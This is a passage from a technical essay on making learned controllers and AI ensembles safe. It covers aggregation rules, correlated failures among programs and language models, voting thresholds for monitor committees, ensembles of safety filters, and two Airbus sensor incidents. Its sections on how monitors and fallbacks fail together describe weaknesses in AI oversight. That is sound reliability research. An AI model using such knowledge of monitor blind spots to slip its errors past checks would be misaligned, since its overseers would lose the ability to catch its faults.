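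Examining the reasoning behind the votes can also help. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, studied cases where most language-model agents had the wrong answer to a maths problem and a minority had the right one. Majority voting gets none of these right, by definition. An auditing model that compared the arguments where they diverged recovered the right answer in 65 percent of these cases on one set of problems and 82 percent on another. This approach would not help after a common shift, because no minority would have the right answer.

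Outside information does not help if it is wrong in the same cases. In Krishnamaneni's model with the 80 percent error rate, a checker that always fails during shared failures leaves 11.80 percent of verdicts wrong even if it reviews every case, slightly more than with no checker.

### Which rules limit the damage

Limiting the output doesn't require knowing whether the proposals are right, but it can also block correct actions. A rule that stays within R of the fallback's action cannot take a correct action further away, even if every proposal is perfect. With a limit of 0.5 metres per second, the cart is safe from the faulty sensor but never reaches its proper speed of 1.0.

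The table shows the results of this test for all the rules. For the rules that take a single learned action, that action is 1.0 before the shift and 6.0 after it. The fallback, standing still, does not share the fault.

| Rule | Normal speed (m/s) | Speed after a common shift of +5 (m/s) | What limits a common error of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median or medoid of the five copies | 1.2 | 6.2 | Nothing |
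| Weighted median, fallback weight 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.0 | Nothing |
| Weighted mean, fallback weight 0.4 | 1.63 | 4.63 | Nothing; 60% of the error remains |
| Fixed mix, λ = 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | Nothing; 30% of the error remains |
| Weighted median, fallback weight above 0.5 | 0 | 0 | The learned proposals have no effect |
| Limit of δ = 0.5 around the fallback | 0.5 | 0.5 | At most 0.5 from the fallback |
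| Projection with a fixed radius of 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | At most 2 from the fallback |
| Median with fixed values at −2, 0 (four times) and 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | At most 2 from the fallback |
| Simplex switch | 1.0 if recoverable | 6.0 if recoverable, otherwise 0 | The next state must be recoverable |
| Probability-ratio rule, c = 4 | Random | Random | No action more than 5 times as likely as under the fallback |
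| Consensus sampling | Random | Random | Nothing, if the fault affects more than k − s of the k models |

In a weighted median, no fallback weight gives a useful compromise. Depending on the weight, five copies that agree can either take the cart to any speed or not move it at all. A median that includes several fixed values does allow a useful compromise, and it also rejects a single outlier, which projecting a single learned action cannot do.

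Projection limits the damage only if its radius doesn't grow with the learned action. The simplest version of PROP, from Li and colleagues, is equivalent to a fixed mix, so it sets no limit. The falling trust parameter of Li and colleagues limits how long the learned policy has influence, but not how large that influence can be during that time.

The probability-ratio rule limits how often the combined system takes an action, but not how extreme that action can be. If the fallback drives at 6 metres per second once in 1,000 decisions, the combined system does so at most 5 times in 1,000, even if the learned policy proposes it every time. The fallback therefore has to choose at random among several reasonable actions. If it always stood still, every other speed would have zero probability and the cart would never move. Prinster and colleagues choose their limit from recorded outcomes of the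 safe policy, so a fault in the learned policy cannot distort that data.

Consensus sampling assumes that s of the models are safe, and this number determines how many models can share a fault. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that if all the models produce unsafe outputs, their algorithm will too.

Each of these limits applies to a single decision, so if a fault persists, a cart limited to 0.5 metres per second can still move forward 5 metres in ten seconds. The limits are also measured from the fallback's action, so if the faulty sensor adds 5 metres per second to that action too, the same cart drives at 5.5 metres per second.

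## How often real systems err together

Researchers have measured how often the members of a voting system fail together by running them all on the same tests. They have done this for ordinary programs, language models and safety filters. Software engineers did it first. They hoped to make critical software reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a vote among their outputs decides the result.

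### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In the best-known test of this method, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

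All 27 programs passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million more and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But failures coincided far more often than they would have if the programs had failed independently, and on some inputs eight programs failed together.

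Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, which is about 27 times lower than the observed rate.

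Many of the coinciding failures came from faults that had nothing visibly in common and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. One possible explanation, from a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Ghanem (2026) applies this model to AI systems in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Suppose a tenth of all inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on 41 percent of the hard inputs and 1 percent of the easy ones. Each program then fails 5 percent of the time overall. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of input, both fail together 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent if their failures were independent across all inputs.

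Supporters of N-version programming objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that no controlled experiment had shown this. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The study used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages. Each combination produced one program, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200-case acceptance test.

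To predict the number of joint failures, Ron and colleagues took each program's own failure rate and calculated the probability that no program fails on a given input and the probability that exactly one does. The remainder is the probability that two or more fail. Independence predicted 115.36 such inputs in a million, and the experiment produced 429. The researchers then tried every possible group of three programs:

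| | Single programs | Groups of three, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 48 | 17,296 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| No observed failure | 27 (56%) | 11,844 (68%) |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

The programs' failures were clearly dependent, but voting still cut the average number of failures by two thirds. Both results follow from one geometric mistake that many of the programs shared.

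Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

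Ron and colleagues don't list how many programs failed on each input, but their totals fit exactly if 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on ten other inputs. A group of three then fails on all 419 inputs if it contains at least two of the 18, as 5,406 groups do. Another 46 groups contain both of the other two programs and fail on the ten inputs. That makes 5,452 groups with a failure and leaves the 11,844 without one.

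Voting removed the errors that only one member made, including about 10,000 failures of the worst program, but not those that two of the three members shared. Much of the improvement in the average comes from outvoting that one program. The correlations that Ron and colleagues report between programs indicate that this program is also one of the 18 that share the 419 failures. Without it, 17 of those programs remain, and 4,760 of the remaining 16,215 groups contain at least two of them. The average then falls to about 173 failures for single programs and about 123 for groups, so voting removes less than a third of the failures.

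The shared mistake also affected only a minority of the 48 programs. Because 27 never failed, a vote among all 48 would have been right on every input, but nobody could have known this before the test. If the specification had led 30 programs into the same mistake, that vote would have been wrong on all 419 inputs.

Using different tools did not reliably prevent shared errors. In 87 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and the circle mistake appeared in all three programming languages. But none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. The acceptance test had little chance of catching the mistake, because a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8 percent chance of showing up in 200 random cases.

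The study covers one specification, with one program from each pairing, and measures correctness against a single reference program. The exact counts would probably change if the agents wrote their programs again.

### Language models that are all wrong

A rule that selects one answer from a group of models cannot be right when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 language models from 21 providers, ranging from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Neither a vote among them nor a program that picks the best model for each problem could therefore score above 94.8 percent.

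Chen compared this rate with what the correlations between the models' errors would predict. The prediction was 2.1 percent under the assumption behind the formula of Turkmen and colleagues, that all the models share one normally distributed factor. Allowing a different correlation for each pair of models raised the prediction only to 2.3 percent. Because seventeen problems are not many, the 95 percent interval for the true rate is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent, but both predictions lie below it.

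Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often the whole group fails. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. This can happen if the number of wrong models is always one or three, or if it is always zero or two. In the first case, all three are wrong 25 percent of the time, and the majority is wrong only then. In the second case, all three are never wrong together, but the majority is wrong 75 percent of the time.

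Some of these universal failures may come from flaws in the test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) examined five multiple-choice questions that all 15 models they tested got wrong. They judged one question ambiguous, traced another to a contested legal doctrine, and found that a third referred to a document the models had not received.

The format of a question also affects how often models fail together. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7 percent of them. With options to choose from, at least one model in a large group is likely to guess correctly, which makes universal failure look rarer than it is.

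On the Colombian law test, a majority vote of the 15 models answered 84.3 percent of 305 multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

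The vote did so badly for two separate reasons. The models' average accuracy was 74.6 percent, and 15 independent models of that accuracy would produce a correct majority about 98 percent of the time, so shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. The vote also gave the weakest model, at 57.7 percent, the same weight as the strongest. It still beat 11 of the 15 models. Testing a plain majority doesn't establish Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that no aggregation rule can recover the missing answers without supervision, although identifying the best model does require test results.

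### Setting the voting threshold from measured errors

A group of five that approves or rejects actions can set its threshold anywhere from one approval to five, not only at a majority. A higher threshold blocks more bad actions but also more good ones, so the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often members make the same mistake at the same time.

For example, suppose five monitors each approve 90 percent of good actions and 20 percent of bad ones. Good and bad actions are equally common, and approving a bad action costs four times as much as blocking a good one. The expected cost is then the share of good actions blocked plus four times the share of bad actions approved:

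| Approvals required | Cost if errors are independent | Cost if all five approve together in a tenth of bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

In the last column, each monitor still approves 20 percent of bad actions. Requiring four approvals works best when errors are independent. With the shared error, requiring three works better, because a stricter vote blocks more good actions and still lets through the bad ones that every monitor approves.

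*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tested this approach on 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Li and Hai used half the items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations between models, separately for good and bad cases. They chose thresholds from these estimates and measured the resulting loss on the other half.

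On their scale, a simple majority had an average cost of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by the costs of the two mistakes, assuming independent errors, lowered this to 52.50, and including the measured correlations lowered it to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering costs, although the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41 percent of cases. A team with little data could start with the costs.

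The votes also show that asking one model several times helps little. The median correlation between repeated samples from the same model was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples lowered the cost by only 0.001 on average, before the scaling used for the figures above. The average correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6.

The fallback's weight in a weighted median also sets a threshold, so an engineer with records of past errors could choose that weight the same way.

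### Ensembles of learned safety filters

There is less evidence for systems that control machines. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, trained five safety value functions for a simulated car overtaking on a highway. Each is a network that estimates how far from an accident the car would stay if a learned fallback took over. A positive value means the network predicts that the state is recoverable, in the Simplex sense.

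Because the networks' estimates can be too high, the researchers compared each network's estimates with simulated results and subtracted a safety margin. The main controller, which did nothing to avoid other cars, kept control as long as at least one of the five networks gave the next state a positive value. Otherwise, the fallback for the network with the highest value took over.

| Controller | Trials with a collision or a departure from the road, out of 50 |
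|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 23 |
| With the worst single filter | 11 |
| With the best single filter | 1 |
| With all five filters | 2 |

A single filter averaged about four trials with violations. The ensemble therefore did about as well as its best member, without anyone having to know which one was best. With only 50 trials, the difference between one violation and two is not meaningful, and even the difference between two and four could be chance.

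The five networks differed only in their random starting values. The study doesn't report how often they were wrong about the same states, so it can't show whether all five would be wrong about a new kind of traffic. The rule also lets one network's overly optimistic estimate keep the fallback from taking over.

In an earlier study, *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, Tabbara and Sibai (2024) varied more than the starting values. They trained networks to classify driving actions as safe or unsafe from simulated camera images, using three training methods and two pretrained image networks, CLIP and VC1. For each combination of method and pretrained network, they trained five models with different starting values and settings.

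| Models in the majority vote | Safe actions recognized (%) | Unsafe actions recognized (%) | Reduction in errors compared with the average member (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: one method, VC1 | 77.1 | 73.1 | 6.2 |
| 10: the same method, both image networks | 84.2 | 69.3 | 18.5 |
| 15: three methods, VC1 | 70.2 | 81.3 | 24.9 |
| 30: three methods, both image networks | 77.0 | 81.0 | 36.8 |

The 30 mixed models recognized 8 percentage points more of the unsafe actions than the first five did, and the same share of safe ones. This suggests that differences in training and image processing help more than new starting values, but the mixed groups were also larger. With one of the three training methods, though, adding the second image network reduced the vote's advantage.

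Even the best ensemble approved about one unsafe action in five. In a separate test on towns absent from the training data, voting helped less. It reduced errors on actions by 9.4 percent, down from 10.7 percent, with one training method, and by 0.9 percent, down from 2.4 percent, with another. The new towns had similar accident patterns, so they were a mild test. The networks also only classified recorded actions and did not control a car.

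### From answers to actions

The percentages for language models do not transfer directly to steering angles or speeds, because test answers are either right or wrong, while actions can be wrong by different amounts and in different directions. Suppose the right speed is 1 metre per second and three copies of a policy propose −2, 1 and 4. Two of the three are badly wrong, but their errors have opposite signs, so the median is exactly right. A count of joint failures would overstate the problem in this case.

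The count can also miss small shared errors that add up. If every copy steers half a degree too far right, each proposal may be within tolerance, so the test records no failures, but the car still drifts out of its lane after enough steps.

A robot's errors can also build up from step to step, unlike errors on separate test questions. The question-answering studies are good evidence that systems from different developers can share mistakes, but an engineer has to measure how often copies of a particular robot policy do.

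### Measuring dependence in one's own system

The basic measurement of how often components err together requires a record of what every component proposed in the same situations, including proposals the system did not execute. It also requires a correct action for comparison, from a human expert or a slow but reliable planner, and a definition of failure, such as proposing a speed more than 1 metre per second too high.

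For two components, Ghanem divides the observed rate of joint failures by the product of their separate failure rates. Suppose one policy fails in 200 of 10,000 situations and another in 300. If their failures were independent, we would expect 6 joint failures. If they actually fail together in 48 situations, the ratio is 8.

With more components, the count should include only the joint failures that make the aggregation rule fail. A median of five fails when at least three proposals are wrong in the same direction. If each copy independently proposes too high a speed in 2 percent of situations, at least three should do so together less than once in 10,000 situations. Forty such cases in 10,000 would be strong evidence of a common cause. The experiments with 27 and 48 programs counted every situation where two or more failed, which tests independence but doesn't show how often a median would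 fail.

The same idea works for a policy and its monitor. An engineer can insert artificial bad actions into recorded drives, measure the share that the monitor misses, and compare it with the share of the policy's own bad actions that the monitor misses. If the monitor misses 2 percent of the artificial errors but 10 percent of the policy's, the ratio is 5, meaning the monitor is five times as likely to miss an error the policy actually makes. The artificial errors should be about as large as the real ones, since otherwise they may be easier to detect.

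Successive decisions should not count as separate evidence. At 50 decisions a second, a reflection that makes every copy err for two seconds produces 100 joint failures from a single event. Counting whole trips or encounters is safer, even though it leaves far fewer data points.

This method can't measure very rare joint failures. If two components each fail once in 10,000 situations, independence predicts a joint failure once in 100 million. Confirming a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million situations without a joint failure, or 570 years at one per minute. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. A test can still reveal dependence, even though it can't rule out very rare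 shared failures.

The test conditions should be new to every component. Copies of a policy may seem to err independently in the warehouse where they all trained, because their remaining errors there are small and random, but then fail together under the lighting of another building. Splitting the data by building, season or camera tests for this, while a random split puts nearly identical scenes in the training and test sets. How components are selected can also distort the result. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of acceptance cases, because a common set could have filtered out faults that the programs shared.

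A fault that affects several components at once may take years to occur by itself, so engineers should also create such faults deliberately. They can tilt a camera by two degrees, add a constant error to a speed sensor, delay the images by a tenth of a second or put a sticker on the table. Each disturbance should reach all the components that would share it in operation, and engineers should record how far and in which direction each proposal moves.

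Neither a median nor a disagreement monitor helps much if all the proposals move by nearly the same amount. If five proposals instead move by −3, −1, 0, 2 and 4 metres per second, the median has a good chance of staying near the right speed.

Ghanem's list of what two AI systems can share is a useful guide to which disturbances to try. It includes training data, the underlying model, the training procedure, the surrounding software and the standard against which a check compares its result. Systems on a robot can also share things such as a camera, a clock, a map and a power supply. A disturbance that moves all the proposals may also change what the fallback and the monitor measure, so both should go through the same tests.

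## Fallbacks and checks that do not share the fault

A fallback protects against an error only if the error does not also affect the fallback. A correctness proof cannot rule out that the error affects both, because the proof starts from the measured state.

The car in the earlier example drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose its learned policy, monitor and fallback all get their distances from one camera system, which overestimates every distance by 25 percent in haze. The monitor triggers the fallback when the measured distance is close to 40 metres, but the wall is really about 32 metres away. The fallback brakes as its designers proved it would, but the car still hits the wall at about 9 metres per second. If the monitor and fallback had used a radar that haze does not affect, the car would have stopped in time.

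In the design that Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) present in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, no learned component can get an action past the shield, however bad its predictions are. But they assume that the shield's information about free space is correct, and they exclude sensor blind spots from the guarantee.

### Four kinds of separation

A fallback can differ from the learned policy in its sensors, method, data and specification. Each difference removes some shared causes of error but leaves others.

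| What the fallback has of its own | Common causes this removes | Common causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A dirty camera, a miscalibrated speed sensor | Weather that affects both kinds of sensor, the same misreading of a correct measurement |
| Method, such as a braking formula instead of a network | Weaknesses typical of trained networks, such as sensitivity to a sticker | Wrong measurements, situations that are hard for any method |
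| Data, including maps and calibration | A gap in one training set, an outdated map | Situations missing from both collections |
| Specification | An omission in one list of requirements | Hazards that neither author thought of |

The specification is probably the easiest source of shared faults to overlook. If it requires a warehouse cart to stop for "people and vehicles", two teams can build systems with different sensors and methods, and neither system will have to stop for a fallen ladder. Tests written from the same specification will not reveal the omission. A second author who starts from the hazards might instead write "stop for anything solid in the path".

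Whatever the policy and the fallback still share can cause most of their joint failures, as in the example of the nine policies. If each fails on one trip in 1,000 and only 1% of these failures are shared, both fail on about one trip in 90,000, or 11 times as often as if their failures were independent.

### Two frozen sensors against one

On two Airbus flights, a safety function relied on sensors that failed together. The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets an aircraft, and the wings stall if it becomes too large. A320-family airliners measure it with three small vanes on the fuselage. When the measured angle passes a threshold, a protection in the flight computers lowers the nose and limits how far the pilot can raise it. This protection is both a monitor and a fallback, and the pilots correspond to the learned policy.

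Germany's air accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015), describes how the computers of an A321 compare the three readings:

1. They calculate the average of all three.
2. They reject a sensor's data unit if its reading differs from the average by more than a set limit.
3. As long as units 1 and 2 are both still accepted, they use only those two readings in later calculations.

This works against a single bad sensor. But suppose two sensors freeze at the same value x while the third correctly reads y. The average is (2x + y)/3, so each frozen sensor differs from it by a third of the gap between x and y, and the correct sensor differs by two thirds. As the gap grows, the correct sensor's difference always reaches the limit first. Mid-value selection would not help, because the middle value is x.

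On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao in the rain (Aviation Safety Network, *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*). According to BFU, sensor 1's reading froze at 4.2 degrees after about eight minutes, and sensor 2's froze at 4.6 degrees a minute later. At first this had no effect. But the protection's threshold falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and by 08:03:52 it had fallen to 4.2 degrees, while the computers were using an angle of 4.5 degrees. At that moment the co-pilot, who had noticed something odd in the speed display, switched off the autopilot. With the autopilot off, the protection acts as soon as the angle reaches the threshold, so it lowered the nose.

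The co-pilot pulled his stick as much as three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still went from 4.5 degrees nose-up to 3.5 degrees nose-down and descended at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet after losing almost 4,000 feet. The computers rejected the correct third sensor only at 08:04:54, about a minute after the protection had acted. The two frozen sensors could cause the descent before outvoting the third because the calculation had never used its reading.

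The rejection then misled the people looking for the fault. A failure message named sensor 3, and the airline's technicians at first suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew tried this, saw no change and switched it back on. For almost an hour, the commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back to fly level. The technicians then compared the readings and suspected sensors 1 and 2. When the crew switched off unit 2, the computers changed to a mode with fewer protections, and the autopilot worked again. The aircraft landed safely.

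Six years earlier, the same kind of fault had disabled the protection while a crew was relying on it. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways flight 888T left Perpignan to check an A320 before it went back to its owner at the end of a lease. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering the sensors, and water got into two of them and froze during the cruise (David and Sartorius, *Hands across the sea*, 2011). This happened at about 32,000 feet, and the two sensors did not move again (*Information Sheet I*, from BEA, the French investigation bureau). They read 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to BEA's full report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010), which Albright reproduces in part on his aviation website.

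Near the end of the flight, the crew slowed the aircraft at about 3,000 feet to test the protection, although Airbus's manual for such checks specifies 14,000 feet for this one. The computers were still receiving an angle normal for cruising, so the protection did not act. The displayed limit speeds fell with the aircraft's speed, so the aircraft never reached them. At 99 knots a stall warning sounded, which indicates that the third sensor was still working. The captain increased thrust and lowered the nose. But the automatic trim had already moved the tail surface to its full nose-up position, and ten seconds after the warning the computers changed to a mode without automatic trim. The nose rose past 50 degrees, the crew lost control, and the aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

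### What changed, and which checks were independent

According to David and Sartorius, the four recommendations that followed the crash covered flights without paying passengers, the qualification of equipment, changes between control modes and recovery from an approaching stall. They did not cover the comparison of the three sensors. In December 2012, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2012), published an emergency procedure for blocked sensors on the A320 family, which required pilots to keep one data unit on and switch two off. The Lufthansa crew nevertheless found no suitable procedure in its handbook.

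About a month after that incident, Airbus warned operators that if two or three sensors block at the same angle, even holding the stick fully back may not stop the descent. Its provisional remedy was again to switch off two of the three units, which deliberately disables the protection. BFU reports that the regulator made the procedure mandatory the next day. A US Department of Transportation rule requires new flight computers that are better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

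A computer could detect a stuck sensor, without comparing it with the others, by checking whether its reading changes when the aircraft's speed or attitude changes. On the Lufthansa flight, the readings stayed frozen for about an hour and a half.

The XL Airways aircraft had a check that used different data. One computer estimated its weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The frozen sensors affected only the first estimate, so the two differed and a message to check the weight appeared. The crew did not notice the message, and an independent check is of little use if its result doesn't reach somebody who can act on it.

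A common cause can also produce errors that differ. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated a flight on which blocked drain holes kept water in the airspeed probes. All three systems gave wrong speeds at various times. The aircraft detected the problem and disconnected the autopilot. However, the crew did not recognize the wrong speeds, and other alerts at first pushed the most useful one off the screen.

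### Four designs for a highway car

Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, compare four ways of arranging such components in a car that drives itself on highways without supervision:

- Triple redundancy uses three complete driving systems with different software. A simple voter selects an output on which at least two of them roughly agree.
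- The channel-wise doer/checker/fallback design has a driving system, a fallback and one monitor that checks both. It resembles Primary-Guardian-Fallback.
- The layer-wise doer/checker/fallback design gives the driving system and the fallback a monitor each.
- AD-EYE uses a monitor with simpler perception to set limits for the driving system. A fallback takes over if the driving system breaks them, but nothing checks the fallback's own path.

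If no acceptable path remains, all four designs execute a stopping manoeuvre that the car has stored in advance.

In the model, each complex component fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and each voter or selector once in a million hours. In the basic settings, common causes account for 12.5 percent of the complex components' failure rate. A failed component gives wrong outputs 30 percent of the time and no output the rest of the time. The stored manoeuvre succeeds 85 percent of the time. Drago and colleagues calculate the probability that the car is still operating, has stopped safely or has reached an unsafe state after up to 35,000 hours. They also calculate how each design ends in the very long run.

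| Design | Avoiding an unsafe state over 35,000 hours | Still operating over 35,000 hours | Ending safely in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | Best | Third | About the same as triple redundancy with rare disagreement |
| Channel-wise | Second by the end | Fifth | Second |
| AD-EYE | Fourth | Fourth | Best |
| Triple, sound systems disagree once in 1,000,000 hours | Third by the end | One of the best two | Low |
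| Triple, once in 100,000 hours | Fifth | One of the best two | Low |
| Triple, once in 10,000 hours | Worst | Worst | Better than the other triple versions |

The layer-wise design and triple redundancy with few disagreements can keep the car running after some failures, but with fewer working components left to handle the next one. The channel-wise design avoids this risk by starting an emergency stop after any single failure, which reduces operating time.

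In the triple design, using different software makes shared bugs less likely, but working systems may then propose paths too different for the voter to match. Each such disagreement triggers the stored manoeuvre, which fails 15 percent of the time in this model. When disagreements are frequent, they do more harm than broken components.

Drago and colleagues then varied the common-cause share from 5 percent to 15 or 20 percent (they give both figures for the upper end). The ranking by mean time to failure did not change, and neither did each design's split between safe and unsafe endings. Most designs even lasted longer as the common-cause share grew. To see why, take three components that each fail at a rate λ, with a share c of those failures coming from a cause that hits all three. Failures of any kind then begin at a rate of

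3λ(1 − c) + λc.

If λ is one failure per 100,000 hours, the first failure comes after about 34,500 hours on average when c is 5 percent, and after about 38,500 hours when c is 20 percent. Each component fails equally often in both cases, but more failures coincide when c is higher, so there are fewer separate occasions on which something fails.

This is weak evidence that designs can tolerate systematic errors. The range of shares is narrow, and each affected component in the model seems to give either wrong outputs or none independently of the others. If so, two components that fail together are both wrong in only 9 percent of cases, and the voter accepts a wrong path only if their errors also match. By contrast, the common shift in the earlier theorem always makes every affected proposal wrong in the same way. The model also leaves out repairs and assumes that voters and selectors never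 share a fault. Drago and colleagues, two of whom work for TTTech Auto, have not checked the results against real cars and call the differences indicative.

Two other settings affected the outcomes more. When the share of failures that produce wrong outputs rose from 10 to 50 percent, unsafe endings became more likely for triple redundancy and especially for the layer-wise design. The results for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design barely changed, because these designs try to stop at the first failure. The success rate of the stored stopping manoeuvre had the largest effect on these two designs, because they depend on it more.

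### When the fallback is the hazard

A car can stop exactly as planned and still be in a dangerous place. The Waymo in the October 2025 crash stopped in a freeway lane without trouble, and the crash came more than two minutes later. A car stopped in a freeway lane is therefore not in a recoverable state.

A fallback that drives on slowly to the next exit or shoulder is better than full braking, but it needs a map, the car's position and a view of the traffic, while full braking needs almost no information. The better fallback may therefore depend on the same components whose failure triggered it. One solution is to give it its own small perception system, as AD-EYE does. Another is to avoid routes where the car would have nowhere to stop.

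The Airbus protection has a similar problem. Lowering the nose is the right response to an approaching stall, but when the protection activated needlessly at 31,000 feet, the Lufthansa flight lost about 4,000 feet. At the same descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute, an aircraft at 3,000 feet would reach the ground in 45 seconds, about as long as the co-pilot tried to correct the descent before the commander took over.

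When many vehicles fall back at once, they can also use up the help each one relies on. Suppose each of 1,000 cars stops for help twice a day, for five minutes each time. If the stops are independent, about seven cars are waiting at any moment, which has little effect on the city. But an event that affects every car may leave all 1,000 waiting at once.

The backlog Waymo reported from the San Francisco power cut arose this way, because all the cars asking for confirmation depended on the same group of people. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives five. If an outage raises the number received to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes.

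A fleet test has to trigger the fallback in many cars at once and include the staff, radio network and road space the cars share, because testing one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal this problem. The cars also need something safe to do when they get no answer.

### One fallback or a ladder

A system can have several fallbacks that it tries in a fixed order. When none of its candidate actions passes the shield, Zhong and colleagues' robot first brakes to a stop. It can then back up to the last position where it had an acceptable action, search again with more candidates, or ask a human to take control. If braking were its only fallback, the robot would remain stopped.

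A second fallback helps when the first one fails, though less if they share a weakness. If each fails independently in 15 percent of cases, both fail in 2.25 percent. If instead a common cause makes both fail in 5 percent of cases and their remaining failures are independent, both fail in about 6 percent overall, which is still less than half the failure rate of a single fallback.

The order of fallbacks has to fit the machine. A slow indoor robot can stop first, while a car on a freeway may do better to leave the road first and stop in its lane only as a last resort. Switching between fallbacks can also be dangerous. Each lower Airbus control mode has fewer protections. Switching to a lower mode ended the Lufthansa crew's problem, but on the XL Airways flight the automatic switch removed the trim function while the tail was still set fully nose-up. Engineers therefore need to test each switch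 from the worst state in which the previous mode could leave the machine.

### Counting how often the fallback acts

A car that hardly moves can have as low a collision rate as a well-driven one. Suppose two robots each work 1,000 hours without a collision, but one falls back twice and the other 4,000 times, or every 15 minutes on average. Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that developers should report how often a robot reaches each step of the ladder, alongside its collision rate. Requests for human help should be counted separately, because they determine how many people a fleet needs. So should the largest number of vehicles in fallback at the same moment, because a yearly average would hide a brief spike caused by a power cut.

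A low fallback count is good only if the monitor detects real danger. The protection on the XL Airways flight never intervened before the stall warning, because its sensors had frozen. Zhong and colleagues' main safety measure is the share of collisions that their prediction model misses. Reporting that share with the fallback count helps readers tell whether the count is low because the system rarely needs its fallback or because the monitor fails to detect danger.
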